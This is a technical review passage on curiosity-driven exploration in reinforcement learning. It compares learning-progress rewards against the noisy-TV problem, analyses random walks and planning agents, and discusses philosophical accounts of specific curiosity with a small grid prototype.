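In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and Mars also found that people were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making more progress there. Hou and colleagues cite the monster study as the inspiration for their method, but turning the idea into a reward for a neural network takes some care.

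### Measuring progress in a network

The obvious way to reward progress is to train the world model for one step on what the agent has just seen, then reward the agent for the fall in error. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compares this with other rewards on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts just inside the noisy half and makes 35,000 moves. The score is the world model's average error on the learnable half, where error is the square root of the summed squared errors. By this measure, pure static has an error of √50, or about 7.07.

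| What the agent earned a reward for | Final error on the learnable half | Share of late moves spent there |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| Prediction error | 7.114 | about 0% |
| One-step progress | 2.939 | 32.2% |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.588 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation, given the pixels | 6.842 | 1.3% |
| Random network distillation, given the location | 2.220 | 52.8% |
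| Curiosity-Critic | 1.858 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.736 | 95.3% |

The agent rewarded for prediction error ended up spending all its time with the static. Rewarding one-step progress helped a great deal, but the agent still did worse on average than one that moved at random. This is probably because the world model was tested on the same picture it had just trained on. Even with static, a training step moves the prediction closer to that particular picture, so the agent earns a reward even though the picture will never return. Bhaskara and Wang note that random movement has an unusual advantage here because there are no walls and the learnable half is next to the starting point.

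Their own method begins with a more ambitious reward, the improvement in the world model's error on everything the agent has seen so far. Calculating this directly would mean running the world model over the whole history at every step. But if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, most of the terms cancel. Suppose the error on one observation is 10 when the agent makes it, and later falls to 6, then 3, then 1. The improvements are 4, 3 and 2, which add up to 10 − 1 = 9. Only the first and last errors matter, so the agent can use

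curiosity reward = current error − error that will remain after training

The agent doesn't know the second term yet, so a separate network, the critic, estimates it. After each training step, the critic learns from the world model's remaining error. It only has to learn how hard each cell is to predict, which is easier than predicting the 200 pixels. Its estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true value after about 400 moves, while the world model needed 13,400 moves to bring its average error on the learnable half below 3. If the critic underestimates the noise in some cell, the agent keeps earning a reward there and keeps returning, and the extra visits correct the estimate.

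Time spent in the learnable half doesn't fully explain the results. The agent that sought rarely visited cells spent more of its late moves there than the random agent and still learned much less. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the time it spent on static, but the random agent spent even more time on it. The order of visits may matter too, since the world model trained on one observation at a time and could forget earlier ones.

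Hou and colleagues' method, Learning Progress Monitoring, updates the world model only at intervals, to avoid testing it on a picture it has just learned. When a new observation arrives, the agent records the current model's error before training on it. These records go into a short queue, which holds 100 entries in the maze experiments and 128 in the Atari ones. A second network learns from this queue to estimate the previous model's error. The reward is that estimate minus the current model's error. Both are logarithms, so the reward depends on proportional improvement. Reducing an error from 8 to 4 gives the same reward as reducing it from 2 to 1. For static, the two terms are equal on average, so the reward averages zero. Hou and colleagues proved that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, but it can be larger, so a big reward doesn't prove that the agent learned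 a lot.

The first test of the method used handwritten digits. One image of a 0 always led to the same image again, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The rewards for both fell to about zero after roughly 150 steps. An older method, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps and favoured the random digits in the meantime. In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, the new method visited the most places when one wall showed static (1,434 on average over ten runs) and when standing still replaced the view with a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, a method that rewards observations unlike those in the agent's memory did best, with 1,276.

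The car experiment suggests that protecting an agent against noise makes it explore less when there is no noise. Without the noisy action, Learning Progress Monitoring covered 76.50% of the combinations, while an agent rewarded for disagreement among several world models covered 91.22%. With the noisy action, they covered 67.04% and 61.02%. That last difference is small for five runs whose results varied widely, but noise clearly reduced coverage less for Learning Progress Monitoring. It also had the best score in four of six Atari games. Adding a noisy action lowered its Space Invaders score by 3.9%, while the method that had scored highest in that game without noise lost its entire score. In Montezuma's Revenge, it earned points within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation.

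Blad and colleagues call their method gradient-momentum coupling, and calculate the reward from the world model's weights instead of its errors:

curiosity reward = (1/√d) Σ |gᵢ × mᵢ / sᵢ|

Here d is the number of weights, gᵢ is the observation's push on weight i, and mᵢ is a running average of earlier pushes. The scale sᵢ stops weights with large pushes from dominating the sum. If static pushes a weight up as often as down, mᵢ stays near zero and so does the reward. The vertical bars remove the sign, so an observation that pushes against the recent trend also produces a reward.

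In one test, an agent chose which of four groups of photographs an image classifier would train on. Random labels made 0% of the answers unpredictable in the first group, 50% in the second, 67% in the third and 75% in the fourth. An agent rewarded for prediction error chose the noisiest group far too often, and the classifier's loss over all of training was 23% higher than with an even choice. With gradient-momentum coupling, the agent chose almost evenly, and the loss was only 1% lower than with an even choice. When all the labels were learnable, rewarding prediction error worked slightly better than gradient-momentum coupling on both photographs and handwritten digits.

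The evidence from navigation is stronger. In chains of two, three, four or six rooms, the agent saw only a small area in front of it and earned a task reward in the last room. Turning revealed things that the previous picture hadn't shown, so the world model could not predict them however long it trained. Turning therefore acted like a noisy television, although nothing in the rooms was random. Turns are also easy to recognise from two successive pictures, so training the inverse model favours keeping the details that make them unpredictable. In the six-room chain, the agent rewarded for prediction error spent most of its steps turning and did hardly better than one without curiosity. When Blad and colleagues changed only the reward, to gradient-momentum coupling, the agent learned to reach the goal. They ran each method 50 times, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

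Nobody has compared all three methods in one experiment. Bhaskara and Wang tested their method only on the grid and left out methods that use several world models. Blad and colleagues left out Learning Progress Monitoring because its second network would have made the comparison less direct.

### Progress that isn't real

*Subjective functions* (2025) identifies noisy errors as the main challenge for learning progress, and the monster game shows how serious they can be. A player guessing about the random family is right half the time. If we compare the success rate on the first eight of the 15 guesses with the rate on the last seven, the difference has a standard deviation of √(0.25/8 + 0.25/7), or about 0.26. Luck alone regularly produces an apparent gain or loss of 26 percentage points. These gains and losses cancel out in the long run, but a player may choose the wrong family many times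 first.

Averaging over more observations reduces the noise, and *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) describes an average over a recent window as a less noisy measure of error. All three recent methods also pool information. Learning Progress Monitoring and Curiosity-Critic train a network to predict errors, and gradient-momentum coupling averages gradients. They address noise better than the other difficulties. But a longer average responds more slowly. When Blad and colleagues lengthened the memory of their running averages from roughly 100 updates to 10,000, the agent's choices moved closer to an even split, so the reward guided it less.

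Forgetting is harder to deal with. A neural network that trains on new observations may get worse at predicting old ones. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) points out that rewarding prediction error relies on the reward for a given place only decreasing. Forgetting makes it rise again, especially in games with several stages, where the agent may not see an early stage for a long time.

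Rewards for progress have a similar weakness. Suppose a world model's error on a room falls from 10 to 2, and training in another room then raises it back to 10. If the critic's estimate of the final error is 2, an agent that returns to the first room earns 10 − 2 = 8 again, while one that had remembered the room would earn nothing. Relearning the room is sensible, but if learning each room erases the other, the agent can move between them indefinitely and collect rewards without knowing more than one room at a time.

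Bhaskara and Wang mention forgetting as a reason to reward improvement over the whole history. They don't measure forgetting separately, but their score covers all 450 learnable cells, so a world model that had forgotten many of them would have scored badly. Hou and colleagues train their world model on a store of past observations, which presumably reduces forgetting. None of the three papers tests an agent in a world whose rules change.

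If the world changes, a reward that turns negative when errors rise would drive the agent away just when it needs to learn again. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) therefore argue for ignoring the sign of the change in error, so that getting worse is rewarded as much as getting better. They cite an experiment in which people's exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within a few trials of a change in the task, then gradually fell back.

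Without the sign, however, random gains and losses no longer cancel. In the monster game, luck alone would give the random family an average reward of about 21 percentage points that never fades. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* also warns that using absolute values can reward a model for getting worse.

Absolute values cause problems even when the agent updates its beliefs perfectly. One reward that Viteri and colleagues examine adds up the absolute changes in the agent's beliefs. Take the biased coin C from the previous section, which shows heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1. An agent that learns the answer outright goes from even odds to certainty, which earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. An agent that flips the coin instead earns 0.8 for the first flip and an average of 0.288 for the second. Its average total of 1.088 is more than the reward for learning the complete answer, even though it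 still isn't certain.

Chartouny and colleagues say that no standard formula settles these questions, and *The Curious U* notes that several different algorithms could count as rewarding progress. Anyone who claims that rewarding progress solves the noisy television problem therefore has to specify how the agent measures progress.

### Progress that doesn't show

An agent may also be learning while its measured progress is zero. Blad and colleagues describe one such case, in which error stays flat and then suddenly drops. Learning Progress Monitoring gives no reward during the flat stretch because the previous and current models make equally large errors.

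Curiosity-Critic has a related weakness. The critic learns from the error that remains just after each training step. If that error stays high for a long time, the critic will come to treat it as permanent and the reward will disappear. Feedback corrects an underestimate of the noise but not an overestimate, because an agent with no reason to return collects no new evidence. On the grid this did little harm, perhaps because the cells had related patterns and what the networks learned from one helped with others. Bhaskara and Wang consider it an advantage that their reward ignores errors a particular network can't reduce, and it may well be one for a small network with little time.

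Gradient-momentum coupling could in principle detect learning while the error is flat, if the observations kept pushing the weights in a consistent direction. Blad and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't test this, because the groups of images their method favoured were also the ones whose errors were falling fastest. The closest case was a group that was easy to improve on at first but hard to master. The agent chose it briefly at the start, turned to other groups, and came back about a third of the way through training, when it had little left to learn from the others. This shows that the agent can return to unfinished work, but its early progress on this group was also visible in the error.

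An agent can't tell from a flat record of errors alone whether a source is random or just too difficult for now. More data would not necessarily help, since the errors could always start to fall one step later. If the agent never returns to such sources, it will miss some things it could have learned, but returning too often wastes time on noise. On Bhaskara and Wang's grid, 30% of moves were random whatever the reward, so every agent occasionally returned to cells that no longer rewarded it.

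## When does a curious agent wander at random?

Occasional random moves can help a curious agent, but one that makes only random moves usually learns slowly. Curiosity without a goal can seem much like random movement, because an agent seeking anything new has little apparent reason to turn left rather than right.

None of the four families of curiosity formulas is random. Given the same history, each formula assigns an action the same expected reward, so an agent that always takes the best action moves at random only when several actions tie for best. When curious agents wander, it is because their rewards have run out, their estimates are too noisy, they don't look far enough ahead, or a designer deliberately added randomness.

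### How slowly a random walk covers ground

Suppose an agent in an endless corridor flips a fair coin at each step and moves one cell left or right. If it is x cells from where it started, its squared distance after the next step is either (x + 1)² or (x − 1)², and the average of these is x² + 1. The average squared distance therefore grows by 1 per step and equals t after t steps. The typical distance is √t, or 10 cells after 100 steps and 100 cells after 10,000.

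Now put a wall beside cell 0, so that the agent always steps from cell 0 to cell 1. Let h(k) be the average number of steps it needs to get from cell k − 1 to cell k. The first cell takes one step, so h(1) = 1. After that, half of the agent's moves take it forward, and the other half take it back a cell, so that it has two cells to make up:

h(k) = 1 + ½ [h(k − 1) + h(k)]

This simplifies to h(k) = h(k − 1) + 2, so successive cells take 1, 3, 5, 7 steps and so on. The first n odd numbers add up to n², which is the average time to reach cell n. Lovász (1993) gets the same result by a different argument in *Random Walks on Graphs*. For n = 100, a random walk takes 10,000 steps on average, while directed movement takes 100. The random walk covers the first half of the corridor in a quarter of its total time, on average, and the last cell alone takes 199 steps.

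These figures help explain the zero scores in the Doom maze. The vest was 270 steps from the nearer fixed starting room. In a corridor, a random walk would need 270² = 72,900 steps to get that far, but an attempt lasted only 2,100. This comparison is rough because the maze is not a corridor.

The time a random walk takes to explore a place depends heavily on the layout. In a building where each of 100 rooms has a door to every other room, Lovász's formula gives an average of about 513 steps to visit them all, against a minimum of 99. If a corridor leads out of such a cluster, the walker keeps returning to the cluster, and the time to reach the far end grows with the cube of the number of cells. One-way moves can make exploration even slower. If every wrong move sent the agent back to the start, it would need 2,046 steps on average to reach cell 10, and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ to reach cell 100.

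### Agents that cross the corridor

Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, worked out how an agent should act to gain as much information as possible in a limited number of steps. With τ steps left, the value of action a after history h is

q(τ, h, a) = g(a | h) + average of v(τ − 1, h′)

Here g is the expected information gain from the action itself, h′ is the history once the agent has seen the result, and v is the value of the best action from then on. The average is over the possible results. The best policy is always to take the action with the highest q, so the agent chooses at random only to break ties.

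The exact calculation soon becomes impossible. With two actions and two possible observations, looking ten steps ahead means checking 4¹⁰ (about a million) sequences, and looking twenty steps ahead means checking about a trillion. Sun and colleagues therefore used an approximation in which the agent plans as if its current world model were correct. They proved that the approximate values approach the exact ones over time, provided the agent can get from any state to any other.

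They tested this in a world with two clusters of five states each, joined by a corridor of 50 states. Moves within a cluster had random results, with probabilities that the agent had to learn, while moves in the corridor were completely predictable. An agent acting at random had trouble getting across. By a standard result about random walks, an agent that steps into the corridor has a 1 in 51 chance of reaching the other cluster before returning to the one it left. The planning agent travelled back and forth between the clusters, and so did an agent that took the action with the highest expected information gain at each step. The planner learned fastest, especially early on.

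Another agent received the same kind of reward but got stuck in the first cluster rather than wandering. It used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards without planning ahead. The agent learned how the corridor worked after a few attempts, so it soon valued entering the corridor less than staying in the cluster. Sun and colleagues show typical runs in a single world, which establishes that these patterns occur but not how often.

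An agent can also cross a corridor without planning, by always stepping to the neighbouring cell it has visited less often. The cell behind it has one visit and the cell ahead has none, so it walks straight to cell 100 in 100 steps. At the far wall it may take a couple of extra steps because two neighbours tie, and then it walks back. Burda and colleagues describe rewards based on visit counts as discouraging an agent from revisiting the same states, and here that is enough to keep it moving in one direction. This is a counterexample to the idea that formal curiosity produces random walks, because a bonus based on counts also measures a kind of information gain, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

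However, the agent's speed depends on what it counts. Suppose it counts actions instead of visits, takes whichever action it has tried less often in its current cell, and steps back towards the start when there is a tie. Each time it reaches a new cell, it turns round, walks to the wall and returns before going one cell further. It first reaches cell 1 after 1 step, cell 2 after 4, cell 3 after 9 and cell 100 after 10,000. It never chooses at random, but it takes as many steps as a random walk does on average. If it stepped forward when there was a tie, it would reach cell 100 in only 100 steps.

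Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, tested both rules in 200 randomly generated examples of each of three kinds of world. They measured the error in each agent's estimates of what its actions do. Taking the least-tried action was no better than acting at random in any kind of world. Heading for the least-visited state was better than random in mazes of 36 rooms but worse in the other two kinds, presumably because visiting every place equally often doesn't ensure that the agent learns what every action does there.

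In one of those other kinds, any action could lead to any of ten states, with probabilities that the agent had to learn. Acting at random worked almost as well there as being able to jump to any state at will. Wandering is only a small disadvantage when the states are close together and a single action has little effect on where the agent ends up later.

### Looking only one step ahead

Little and Sommer's mazes were harder because the most informative action might be several rooms away. An agent that chose the action with the highest expected information gain at each step learned no faster there than a random one. When the agent planned ten steps ahead, it learned much faster. It planned with the world model it had learned so far, and an agent that planned with the true layout did only slightly better.

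The one-step agent was at much less of a disadvantage in Sun and colleagues' corridor, where it travelled back and forth between the clusters. So looking one step ahead does not always lead to poor exploration, but the agent cannot tell when something more informative is further away.

A curious agent sometimes does worse than one that acts at random. In *Learning controllable dynamics through informative exploration*, Loxley and Sommer (2025) built a world with two states and two actions. In the first state, one action takes the agent to the second state and the other leaves it where it is. The agent can't leave the second state. It has 20 steps to learn what both actions do in both states.

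At the start, both actions have the same expected information gain. The one-step agent took the action that leads to the second state, so it never learned what the other action does in the first state. A random agent, which tries that other action once on average before leaving, learned more. A third agent, which simulated the remaining steps before each choice, stayed in the first state for six steps, repeating the action that keeps it there, before moving on.

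Loxley and Sommer then used what each agent had learned to plan a task in a larger version of this world. Leaving the first state cost 2, and staying cost 1 per step. The world models of the one-step agent and the random agent both allowed that the "stay" action might eventually lead out, so the plan based on them was to keep staying, for a total discounted cost of 100. The planner's model led to the right plan, which cost 2. The one-step agent's failure had little to do with wandering, since it followed a definite rule that led it directly through a transition it could not reverse.

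### When every direction looks the same

A short-sighted agent walks at random if the nearby rewards have run out and its program breaks ties by chance. Suppose it is in the middle of a familiar stretch of corridor, with new ground 50 cells away in either direction. Neither neighbouring cell has a reward, so the agent chooses a direction at random at each step until it reaches one end of the stretch. This takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 steps on average.

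A planning agent would also be undecided at first, since both edges are equally far away. But after one step, one edge is closer, so the agent keeps going that way and arrives after 50 steps. This still works if later rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, 1 bit of information 50 steps away is worth 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077 bits now, which is small but still more than zero. An agent that plans only ten steps ahead would find no reward and might wander until an edge was within ten steps. Some methods avoid this by sending the agent straight back to the edge of what it knows.

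Rewards that merely shrink don't have to cause wandering. An agent that always takes the best option will choose 0.002 bits over 0.001 as reliably as it would choose 2 bits over 1. Many agents, however, make better actions more likely without always choosing them. A common rule for two actions is

chance of choosing the better action = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is the difference in value and T, the temperature, is a number that the designer chooses. With T = 0.1 and d = 0.5, the agent picks the better action 99.3% of the time. If exploration makes all the rewards a hundred times smaller, d falls to 0.005 and the figure drops to 51%. The agent's preferences are the same as before, but at this temperature they have almost no effect on what it does.

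An agent trained by rewarding whole attempts may behave differently. Once its curiosity reward is zero everywhere, nothing pushes its policy in any direction, so in principle it could keep its old habits. But many designers add a small bonus for varied actions. That bonus would then be the only influence left, and it would push the policy towards random actions. Something similar may have happened to the Super Mario agent whose policy got worse once it had nothing new left to see.

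### When noise hides the better choice

Real differences in reward can also be too small for the agent to detect. Suppose that an agent rewarded for learning progress has to choose between two topics. The true rates of progress differ by 0.01, and each of the agent's estimates has a standard deviation of 0.05. The errors of the two estimates are independent, so the standard deviation of the difference between them is

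√(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071

The true difference is 0.01/0.071 = 0.14 of a standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, the agent picks the better topic 56% of the time, which is close to the 50% it would get by choosing at random.

Averaging 100 estimates for each topic makes the standard deviation ten times smaller. The true difference is then 1.41 standard deviations, and the agent is right 92% of the time. If the topics differed by only 0.005, it would need 400 estimates of each to be right as often. The closer the topics are, the longer it takes to tell them apart, and the less the agent loses by choosing the wrong one. In this example, an agent that compares single estimates loses an average of 0.44 × 0.01 = 0.0044 units of progress per choice.

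A slight preference can still add up if it always points the same way. Suppose moving forward in the corridor is always the better choice and the agent makes new estimates at every step. If it goes forward 56% of the time, it gains an average of 0.11 cells per step, so its distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, t, instead of √t. It reaches cell 100 after about 850 steps, compared with 10,000 if it chose its direction by flipping a fair coin. At 92%, it takes about 118 steps. A path that looks random over twenty steps may be clearly directed over a few hundred. Noise produces something close to a random walk only if the differences are practically zero or the better direction keeps changing.

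The agent must also keep making new estimates. If it relies on one pair of estimates for the whole journey, it will set off in the wrong direction 44% of the time and keep going.

### A direct comparison with a random walker

Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018), in *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, compared several curious agents with a random walker. The agents moved around a square by choosing their acceleration. One point attracted them and several others repelled them, which made some regions hard to reach. Nothing in the square was random. Each agent collected experience for 30,000 steps and trained a world model on it. The researchers then tested the model's predictions for positions, speeds and actions spread evenly over the whole range. They ran every variant 128 times.

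| What the agent earned a reward for | Average error of its world model |
|---|---|
| Boredom-driven curiosity | 1.7% |
| Learning progress | 1.8% |
| Nothing it did (rewards copied from the boredom-driven agent) | 1.8% |
| Nothing it did (random numbers) | 2.1% |
| No reward (random walk) | 22.3% |

The errors are percentages of the largest distance between any two points in the test data. A world model trained on evenly spread data, including places that the agents could not reach by themselves, had an error of 0.8%.

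The boredom-driven agent has a second model, which predicts what will happen next without being given the agent's chosen action. The agent gets a reward when this second model's predictions move closer to those of its main world model. Once the second model can predict the results of the agent's usual behaviour, little reward is left, so the agent has to do something else.

Most of the 13-fold reduction in error must have some cause other than curiosity. The two variants in the middle of the table did almost as well as the curious agents, even though their rewards had nothing to do with what they were doing. One received rewards drawn from those that the boredom-driven agent had earned at the same point in time, and the other received random numbers with an average of zero.

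Persistence is the most likely cause. Yu and colleagues report that the attracting point captured the random walker. When a walker chooses a new acceleration at every step, its accelerations mostly cancel out, but even a meaningless reward can make an agent favour some actions and repeat them for long enough to escape. The random walker's problem was clearly the data it had collected, since another 30,000 rounds of training on the same data only reduced its error to 22.1%.

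This experiment is good evidence that curious agents don't behave like random walkers, but weaker evidence that curiosity causes the difference. The advantage of real curiosity over random rewards was 0.3 percentage points. It may be larger when an agent has to find something specific, like the vest in the Doom maze, which agents rewarded with random numbers never reached.

### Randomness on purpose

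Designers often build some chance into a policy to make the agent explore. Language-model agents vary in a similar way, since they usually pick their words partly by chance. A moderate amount of chance does little harm to an agent that otherwise heads steadily toward its goal. An agent that heads down the corridor but makes 30% of its moves by coin flip reaches cell 100 in about 142 steps.

Some theories treat variety as the only aim. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, a review published in January 2026, argues that an agent that only maximizes an ordinary reward eventually repeats itself, because once it has learned enough, it always takes the one best action for each situation. Animals rarely behave like this. The review cites rats that explored a maze when they could have stayed in a cage with free food, and zebrafish that kept moving although all places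 were about equally rewarding.

Its leading alternative is the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for keeping open as wide a variety of future actions and states as possible. In simplified form, the agent maximizes the expected total of

γᵗ × [H(A | s) + w × H(S′ | s, a)]

over all future steps t. H(A | s) is the entropy of the agent's own choice of action, H(S′ | s, a) is the entropy of what happens next, γ is the discount factor, and w sets how much the second term counts. The first term is a direct reward for being unpredictable, so the best policy involves chance even in a world that has none.

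The result is still not a plain random walk. Suppose that w is zero, γ is 0.9, and the agent has to choose between two doors. One leads to a dead end where it can only stand still, which is worth nothing. The other leads to a room where it will always have two actions to choose from. Each choice there is worth 1 bit, so the room is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 bits. Under the best policy, the odds of choosing the room are 2 to the power of 0.9 × 10, or 512 to 1. The agent chooses the room almost every time and then acts at random inside. Similarly, it would go straight to food if running out of energy would leave it with no choices.

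According to the review, information gain is approximately a special case of this formula, in which s stands for the agent's beliefs and w is large. The approximation is rough. For the biased coin, source C, expected information gain falls to almost nothing as the agent learns the bias. But every flip still shifts the agent's belief very slightly one way or the other, so the entropy of its next belief never falls below 0.469 bits. An agent rewarded for that entropy could keep flipping the coin long after it had learned the bias.

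An agent can also avoid repetition without acting randomly. The review's argument about collapse applies to rewards that stay the same however often the agent collects them. The agent that counts visits never chooses at random, but each visit makes a cell less attractive, so it can't settle anywhere.

The review acknowledges that seeking variety can also go wrong. Its example is a hypothetical gambler who finds an enormous roulette table with countless possible bets. Every spin opens up more paths than anything outside the casino could, so a gambler who wants only variety never leaves the table.

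## How can an agent stay curious about a chosen target without drifting?

Unlike a gambler who wants only variety, one who wants to know whether the roulette wheel is biased will watch a few thousand spins, reach a conclusion and leave. The target determines where to look, which observations matter and when to stop. An agent rewarded for learning in general has no such target, so it may leave a question half answered as soon as something else offers more to learn.

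### What counts as a target

A target is a question whose answer the agent lacks but could recognise. In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) explain this with a detective story by G. K. Chesterton. The reader learns of a splash of dark fluid on the wall of an otherwise tidy room and wonders how it got there. The reader doesn't know the answer but knows what walls and fluids are, and can combine these ideas into a description that the answer must fit. On the next page, a waiter says that two clergymen threw soup at the wall, and a reader who trusts the waiter stops wondering.

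The philosopher Ilhan Inan calls such a description an inostensible concept, roughly a known unknown. It lets the reader plan, for instance by turning the page or asking someone who has finished the book. It also lets the reader reject things that aren't answers. If the next page listed the restaurant's menu, the reader would learn something but still not know about the wall. A reward for any information gain would treat the menu and the waiter's remark alike.

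Ady and colleagues also insist on separating the situation that raises a question from the one that answers it. Most curiosity rewards don't make this distinction. The agent gets them for being somewhere new or surprising, which encourages it to go back. But a reader who wants to know about the splash gains nothing by rereading the sentence that mentions it. Going back helps with only some questions. Someone who hears a floorboard creak and wonders whether their step caused it may have to step on it several times, because the answer is a pattern that no single observation can establish.

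### What should end the search?

Philosophers disagree about what a curious creature seeks. The dispute matters to a designer because each view implies a different rule for when an agent should stop looking.

Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, defends a refined version of the traditional view that curiosity is a desire for knowledge. The desire must be for knowledge for its own sake, since someone who needs medicine may want to know whether the pharmacy is open without being curious about it. It must also be a desire to gain knowledge, since wanting to keep knowledge you already have isn't curiosity. Other desires may outweigh it, for example if learning what was in a box would kill you. Haziza also argues that a true and justified belief isn't enough to end curiosity. Someone who correctly believes that their lottery ticket lost, because nearly all tickets do, can still be curious about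 the result.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers objects in *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024) that definitions like this make animal curiosity hard to explain. A rat that desires knowledge would apparently need some idea of its own mind, and there is little evidence that rats have such an idea. Carruthers proposes instead that the content of curiosity is a question. A monkey checking two hiding places is moved by the question of where the food is, which is about food, not the monkey's state of mind.

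Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, replies that Carruthers is unclear about what satisfies this state, which is knowledge in some passages and any belief that answers the question in others. If any such belief were enough, a false one would satisfy the creature just as well, and it is hard to see why evolution would favour that. In Nagel's view, curiosity aims at gaining knowledge, but the animal doesn't have to think about knowledge, because surprise acts as the reward and usually leads to learning. Surprise here means a violated expectation, so television static is not surprising even though each picture carries many bits, because nobody expects anything in particular from it.

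Nagel cites an experiment by Hsee and Ruan, who left people alone for four minutes with a box of trick pens. On average, people clicked 1.69 pens that they knew were harmless, 1.03 that they knew would give a shock, and 4.16 that might do either. They evidently accepted some pain to settle a trivial uncertainty. The result fits a desire for knowledge and a desire for information about equally well. Nagel also points out that curious people aren't constantly tempted to flip coins, which any simple uncertainty-based account of curiosity has to explain.

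*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* proposes that curiosity is an urge to approach, sniff, handle or watch something. A signal of ignorance triggers the urge, which weakens as the thing becomes familiar. Such an urge is simpler than a desire for knowledge or a question. The paper's main argument against treating curiosity as a question is that curiosity fades gradually. If a young rat in a new maze were asking "What is around here?", sniffing the first corner would answer it, yet the rat keeps exploring. The question could be more demanding, such as where the main landmarks are, in enough detail for the rat to find its way later. But according to the paper, rats, and especially bees, are unlikely to represent anything so elaborate.

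The simplest theory would be a poor specification for a machine that has to stay on a subject, though it may well be right about bees. An agent with only an urge to investigate can explore an object until it is familiar, but it can't tell when it has drifted to a side topic because it has nothing to compare the topic with. If the agent has a question, it can compare the topic with that. Haziza's and Nagel's standard, which requires the agent to know the answer and not merely have one, also gives it a reason to test the answer before it stops.

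### Five properties of specific curiosity

Ady and colleagues surveyed research on people and animals and identified five properties they think curious machines should have. The first is directedness, which means that a curious learner takes steps that should lead to the answer. In one experiment they cite, more people took the stairs when researchers put a trivia question beside a lift and told them the answer was in the nearby stairwell.

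The second property is cessation when satisfied. Once readers of a mystery novel learn who the murderer is, they don't keep going back to the page that reveals it. This seems obvious, but Ady and colleagues found surprisingly little direct evidence for it. The main exception is an experiment in which people saw a blurred picture. Those who then saw the sharp version reported less curiosity than those who didn't.

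Voluntary exposure, the third property, is a preference for situations that raise questions. For example, someone might pick up a mystery novel in order to become curious. The evidence for this preference is mixed. Puzzles and mysteries sell very well, but in four experiments most participants chose not to be teased with a question, even though they would have received the answer. Ady and colleagues suggest that people learn the preference separately for each kind of puzzle, and that the experiments were too unfamiliar for participants to have learned it.

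The fourth property, transience, means that curiosity ends when something else takes the learner's attention. A shopper who sees a magazine at the checkout may badly want to know about a film star's family quarrel, then forget it on the way home. In another experiment, people who had failed to solve a puzzle tried less hard to get the solution when the offer came 24 hours later than when it came immediately.

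The last property is coherent long-term learning, a bias towards questions that connect with what the learner already knows. On the Japanese islet of Koshima, researchers saw a macaque wash sand off a potato, which they had never seen a macaque do before. The same animal was apparently also the first to separate wheat from sand by throwing both into water. Ady and colleagues suggest it may have had a specialised interest in preparing food.

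Directedness helps an agent keep to its target, and cessation releases the agent at the right moment. Transience, however, may release it at a moment that has nothing to do with the question, which is a common way for people to drift. Ady and colleagues value transience because some questions have no answer the learner could ever find. Their example is the location of the nearest teapot orbiting the Earth. A learner that couldn't be distracted might look for the teapot forever.

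### A prototype on a grid

Ady and colleagues built a small agent with the first three of these properties to show how they could work together. The agent moves on an 11-by-11 grid, where it can stay in place or go left, right, straight up or diagonally up. If it moves off the top, it reappears in the middle of the bottom row. The grid contains no task reward.

The square in the centre triggers curiosity, as a bookshop might. Whenever the agent enters it, the program picks one of nine squares in the second row from the top as the target, which corresponds to the page with the answer. The agent then calculates a temporary value for every square. Each move from a square other than the target gives a reward of −1, and the discount factor is 0.9. A square one move from the target has a value of −1, and a square two moves away has a value of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. The centre is four moves from every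 possible target, so its value is −3.44. The agent always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest temporary value, and so takes a shortest route to the target.

When the agent reaches the target, the program deletes the target and resets all the temporary values to zero. The agent also has lasting values, V, which guide it when it isn't curious. *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, Günther and colleagues, 2022) adapted this arrangement from a game-playing program that used temporary values for the current match and lasting ones for principles that hold in every match.

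The lasting values are where the agent's preference for the bookshop comes from. After each move from square x to square x′, the agent changes V(x) by

0.01 × [R + 0.9 × V(x′) − V(x) − V_curious(x)]

R is the task reward, which is always zero here, and V_curious is the temporary value. If all the lasting values are still zero when the agent first leaves the centre, where V_curious is −3.44, the centre gains 0.01 × 3.44 = 0.034. Squares nearer the target gain less, and the target gains nothing. The agent therefore comes to prefer the place where its questions start over the places where they end. Ady and colleagues chose this rule by intuition and had no theory that predicted it would work.

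In the trial described in detail, with steps numbered from 0, the agent reached its first target in step 3. It then had no target and almost no lasting preferences, so it wandered largely at random and didn't enter the centre again until step 16. That visit raised the value of the square from which it had entered by 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.034, or about 0.0003. Each later visit can extend this trail of raised values by one more square. After 5,000 steps, averaged over 30 trials, the centre had the highest lasting value on the grid, values rose along a trail from the bottom row to the centre, and the values of the possible targets stayed close to zero.

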